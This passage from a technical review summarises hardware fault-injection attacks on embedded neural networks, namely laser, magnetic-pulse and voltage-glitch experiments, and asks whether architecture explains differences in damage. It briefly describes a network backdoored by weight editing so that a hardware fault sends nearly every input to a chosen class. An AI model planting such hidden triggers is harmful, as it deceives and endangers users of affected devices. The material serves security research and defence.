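They then adapted the standard gradient search to the laser by skipping bits that were already 1, considering only bits that the beam could reach from one position, and allowing at most 20 faults. Five faults chosen this way, affecting 0.1% of the network's 4,960 parameter bits, reduced the digit network's accuracy from 92% to 39%. Ten faults reduced it to 25%, and additional faults did not lower it further.

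The measured accuracies were almost the same as the simulated ones, though the laser did slightly more damage than predicted, perhaps because the beam also reached neighbouring memory cells. This is good evidence that researchers can simulate such an attack once they know which faults the chip allows. The laser experiments do not test any ranking of architectures, because they covered no convolutional layers and no pair of designs that differed in only one property.

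The beam could also reach only a quarter of the weights during one inference (one run of the network on an input), because each 32-bit memory word holds four 8-bit weights and the beam hit the same bit position in every word. A second beam raised this to half. Ordinary simulations let the attacker combine the most damaging bits from anywhere in the network, which this equipment could not do.

Bit-set faults can also reveal weights. If setting a weight's top bit changes the network's output, the bit must have been 0, so the weight was not negative. In a simulation of a larger digit classifier with 109,000 parameters, Dumont and colleagues recovered 91.9% of the top bits this way. They assumed that changing a top bit from 0 to 1 always has a visible effect if the attacker tries enough inputs.

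### Skipped instructions in a convolutional network

A fault can disrupt a network's program without changing any stored weight. Gaine and colleagues tested three parts of the program for their network that classifies clothing. Without faults, the 8-bit network scored 77% on the 100 images they used. The full-precision version scored 91% on the complete test set, and integer overflows in the software library caused part of the gap.

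The first target was the loop that processes the 32 kernels of the first convolutional layer. In simulations, ending the loop at the 17th kernel or later left accuracy between 75% and 82%, and ending it earlier lowered accuracy progressively more. Magnetic pulses gave nearly the same results, except at two kernels, where the board crashed. When a fault ended the loop at the very beginning, the device repeated its answer for the previous image because the old results were still in memory.

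The damage from ending the loop early depends on which kernels come last. Gaine and colleagues suggest that the first kernels capture most of the useful features. In a simulation that skipped only one kernel, accuracy fell by up to 20%, depending on which kernel was skipped. But a designer could reorder the kernels and adjust the next layer to match without changing the undamaged network's answers. The same fault might then skip important kernels, even though the architecture had not changed.

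The second target was the instruction that stores the bias of a neuron in the first fully connected layer. The fault replaced the bias with a much larger number. The table shows the accuracy, initially 77%, after a fault in each of the first four neurons.

| Neuron | Simulation | Laser | Magnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| 2 | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| 3 | 40% | 41% | 56% |
| 4 | 28% | 28% | 35% |

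A fault in the first neuron's bias made the network answer "T-shirt" for about half of the images, and Gaine and colleagues report comparable results for all 24 neurons in the layer. This agrees with the simulations in which bias flips did far more harm than weight flips, but the cause was different. The library stores biases in 8 bits, so no flip in a stored bias could have produced a value as large as the one this fault caused. Storing biases in few bits therefore does not protect against a faulty instruction that replaces the bias with an unrelated number. In simulation, resetting values outside −2,048 to 2,048 restored the original accuracy.

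The third target was the ReLU code in the same layer. This code replaces negative values with 0, and skipping the replacement lets them through to the next layer. Accuracy fell only to 74% with the laser, as in the simulation. With magnetic pulses it fell to 61%, probably because some pulses also forced positive outputs to 0. In the 2018 laser experiments by Breier and colleagues, a skipped instruction instead always forced ReLU's output to 0, because their program implemented the function differently.

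### One wrong value in a feature map

A convolutional layer can tolerate an extreme error if it affects only one position. Hommes and colleagues aimed magnetic pulses at a microcontroller running 8-bit digit classifiers. The pulse raised one activation in the first convolutional layer's output to 127, the largest value the format allows, and an ordinary network kept its original accuracy.

When the intended fault occurred, networks with a hidden trigger instead assigned nearly every image to a class that the researchers had chosen in advance. In one version, Hommes and colleagues created the trigger by editing the weights of a finished network, without changing its layers. The edited network was still 97.4% accurate when no fault occurred. A network's layout alone therefore does not determine whether an error in a feature map affects its output, because the weights in later layers can suppress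 or amplify the error.

### Glitching one layer at a time

In *Fault Attacks on ML-based Quantum Control and Error Correction*, Etim and Szefer (2025) timed voltage glitches, which briefly disturb a chip's power supply, to hit individual layers of two neural networks on a microcontroller. Both networks help correct errors in quantum computing. One is a fully connected network with two hidden layers that corrects the readings of five quantum bits. The other has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones and chooses corrective actions.

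In the fully connected network, glitches in early layers caused wrong answers more often than glitches in later layers. In the convolutional network, a single glitch in either the first convolutional layer or the final fully connected layer could reduce accuracy from 100% to as little as 21.57%. The convolutional result resembles the simulations in which chosen flips were concentrated near both ends of a ResNet. The fully connected result differs from the chosen-flip tests on a fully connected digit classifier, where the first layer received no flips.

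Simulating bit flips in stored weights measures how much a wrong weight matters, while the results of a glitch experiment also depend on how easily the fault occurs. Etim and Szefer describe the fragile early layers as wide and the less fragile late ones as narrow. A wide layer takes longer to compute on a microcontroller, which leaves more time for a glitch to disrupt an important calculation. The ranking of layers might be different on a chip that computes many neurons in parallel, but Etim and Szefer did not test one.

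### A packaged accelerator

Some embedded systems run their networks on a separate accelerator chip. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) tested one that plugs into a USB port. The researchers ran ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11 on it and delivered a single magnetic pulse per trial, either during inference or while the device was idle with the model loaded. After each pulse, they measured accuracy on 512 ImageNet images. The undamaged networks scored 72.1%, 78.1% and 70.9%, respectively.

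The researchers sorted the trials into four classes. In the first, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal. In the second, it changed by 1 to 50 points. In the third, it fell by more than 50 points and stayed low until they reloaded the model. In the fourth, the device stopped working until they switched it off and on. The table shows the number of trials in each class, out of 256 per row.

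| Network and timing | No change | Smaller change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during inference | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50, during inference | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11, during inference | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18, idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50, idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11, idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

A lasting collapse left accuracy between 1% and 5%, but the device continued to return answers without reporting an error. Reloading the model restored normal accuracy every time, so the pulse must have corrupted something that the device keeps in memory between images. Kučerák and colleagues could not tell whether it was the weights, the compiled instructions or the accelerator's settings. Since pulses on an idle device had the same effect, checking the model only when it loads is not enough. The researchers suggest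 regularly running test images with known answers and reloading the model if the answers change.

An attack can ruin a network without producing extreme class scores. The full output was recorded after 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 cases, class scores reached the limits of the device's number range and the network gave the same answer for every image. In the other ten, the scores stayed in their normal range, but the network's answers covered only about 350 different classes instead of 640.

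The collapse rates of 18% to 31% apply to a position on the chip that the researchers chose because pulses there often caused faults. At random positions on the idle device, only three of 2,750 pulses clearly caused a lasting collapse.

### Did the architecture cause the difference?

On this accelerator, the ranking of the networks depended on when the pulse arrived. VGG-11 had the lowest rate of lasting collapse during inference, at 19%, and the highest when the device was idle, at 29%. Its rate during inference is misleadingly low because the device failed in 40% of those trials, before any collapse in accuracy could appear. In trials where the device kept working, VGG-11 collapsed in 31% and ResNet-18 in 29%, so VGG-11 no longer looks more robust.

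ResNet-50 collapsed more often than ResNet-18 in both conditions, by seven percentage points in one and eight in the other. This is modest evidence against the idea that a larger network is safer. It comes from one trained copy of each network, and the networks also use different building blocks.

VGG-11 had 101 of the smaller changes and the two ResNets had eight between them, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that VGG-11's wide fully connected layers absorb some of the damage. Another possibility is that these layers occupy most of the model's memory, so a fault is more likely to hit a weight that has little effect on its own. Both explanations involve the architecture, but the second concerns where faults land, not how well the network resists them.

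The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its timing was too imprecise to show which layer a pulse hit. The researchers also used only one accelerator and did not run an equally long series of trials without pulses. They describe their ranking of the architectures as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

### What researchers have tested on hardware

Several properties of a network have some hardware evidence behind them, but no experiment has isolated most of them on a complete embedded device.

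| Property | Test on hardware | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | In 2026, Breier and colleagues corrupted weights in four formats in a real memory chip | The networks ran on a separate computer |
| Parameter count | Goswami and colleagues disturbed 8-bit weights while an embedded device loaded them | The networks differed in more than size |
| Layer position | Etim and Szefer glitched individual layers | Layers may differ in how long they run |
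| Biases | Gaine and colleagues corrupted one bias at a time | The faults hit instructions, not stored bits |
| Activation function | In 2018, Breier and colleagues made a processor skip instructions in four functions | They simulated the effect on larger networks |
| Overall architecture | Kučerák and colleagues compared three image classifiers on one accelerator | The networks differed in several properties at once |

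The evidence on dropout, batch normalisation, learning rate, pruning, layer width and lookup-table networks comes from simulations. So does the evidence that bounded activation functions help against large weight errors.

Rowhammer experiments on real DRAM have confirmed that a few chosen bit flips, or random bit flips confined to high-precision tensors, can ruin a quantised network. They used larger computers, not flash-based microcontrollers.

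### How software and chips can imitate an effect of architecture

Two software libraries can make the same network respond differently to the same type of fault. Gaine and colleagues ran their main experiments with the NNoM library, where skipping the loop instruction ended the first convolution early. They then simulated a similar skip with CMSIS-NN, ARM's library, which computes convolution as a matrix multiplication, and the network labelled 98 of 100 images as T-shirts. A researcher who tested a different architecture with each library could mistake the library's effect for an effect of architecture.

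Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, can have a similar effect. Hommes and colleagues compiled their networks for maximum speed and found that the resulting instructions did not match the source code step by step. A different compiler setting could therefore add or remove an instruction whose loss would be harmful, even if the weights and source code stayed the same.

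Memory layout can affect the damage even when the fault is in a weight. Suppose a laser corrupts the first of the four 8-bit weights in every 32-bit word, and the program stores each layer's weights in order. If each neuron has four inputs, every word holds one neuron's weights, so the laser always corrupts the weight for the first input. This could disable that input throughout the layer. If each neuron has five inputs, the faults fall on different inputs in successive neurons. Adding one input could thus change the damage considerably, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the change to fan-in instead of memory layout.

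The chip and the method of attack also affect the result. On the same microcontroller, skipping part of ReLU reduced accuracy to 74% with a laser and 61% with magnetic pulses. Networks whose important weights are negative are less susceptible if the flash memory allows only bit-set faults, but not if the memory allows flips in both directions.

Researchers can also create a false difference between architectures by testing some more thoroughly than others. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) applied voltage glitches to programs that learn from rewards which action to take. One version used a neural network with 340 weights, and the others used a table or a simple linear formula. One search of the neural version covered about the first 4,000 of the 32,182 processor cycles in an inference, while attacks on the simpler versions had mainly targeted the first 400 cycles. Glitches during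 inference changed the network's chosen action in a small fraction of trials, and glitches during training could turn all 340 weights into NaN. Because the searches covered different ranges, the study draws no conclusion about which version is more robust.

Researchers could check for some of these effects by reordering the kernels or neurons within a layer and adjusting the next layer to match. With integer arithmetic and no overflow, the undamaged network would give exactly the same answers as before. If the same fault then did a different amount of damage, the cause must be the order in which the device stores or processes the weights. Repeating the test with a second library and a second copy of the chip would show how much of the remaining difference between two architectures persists.
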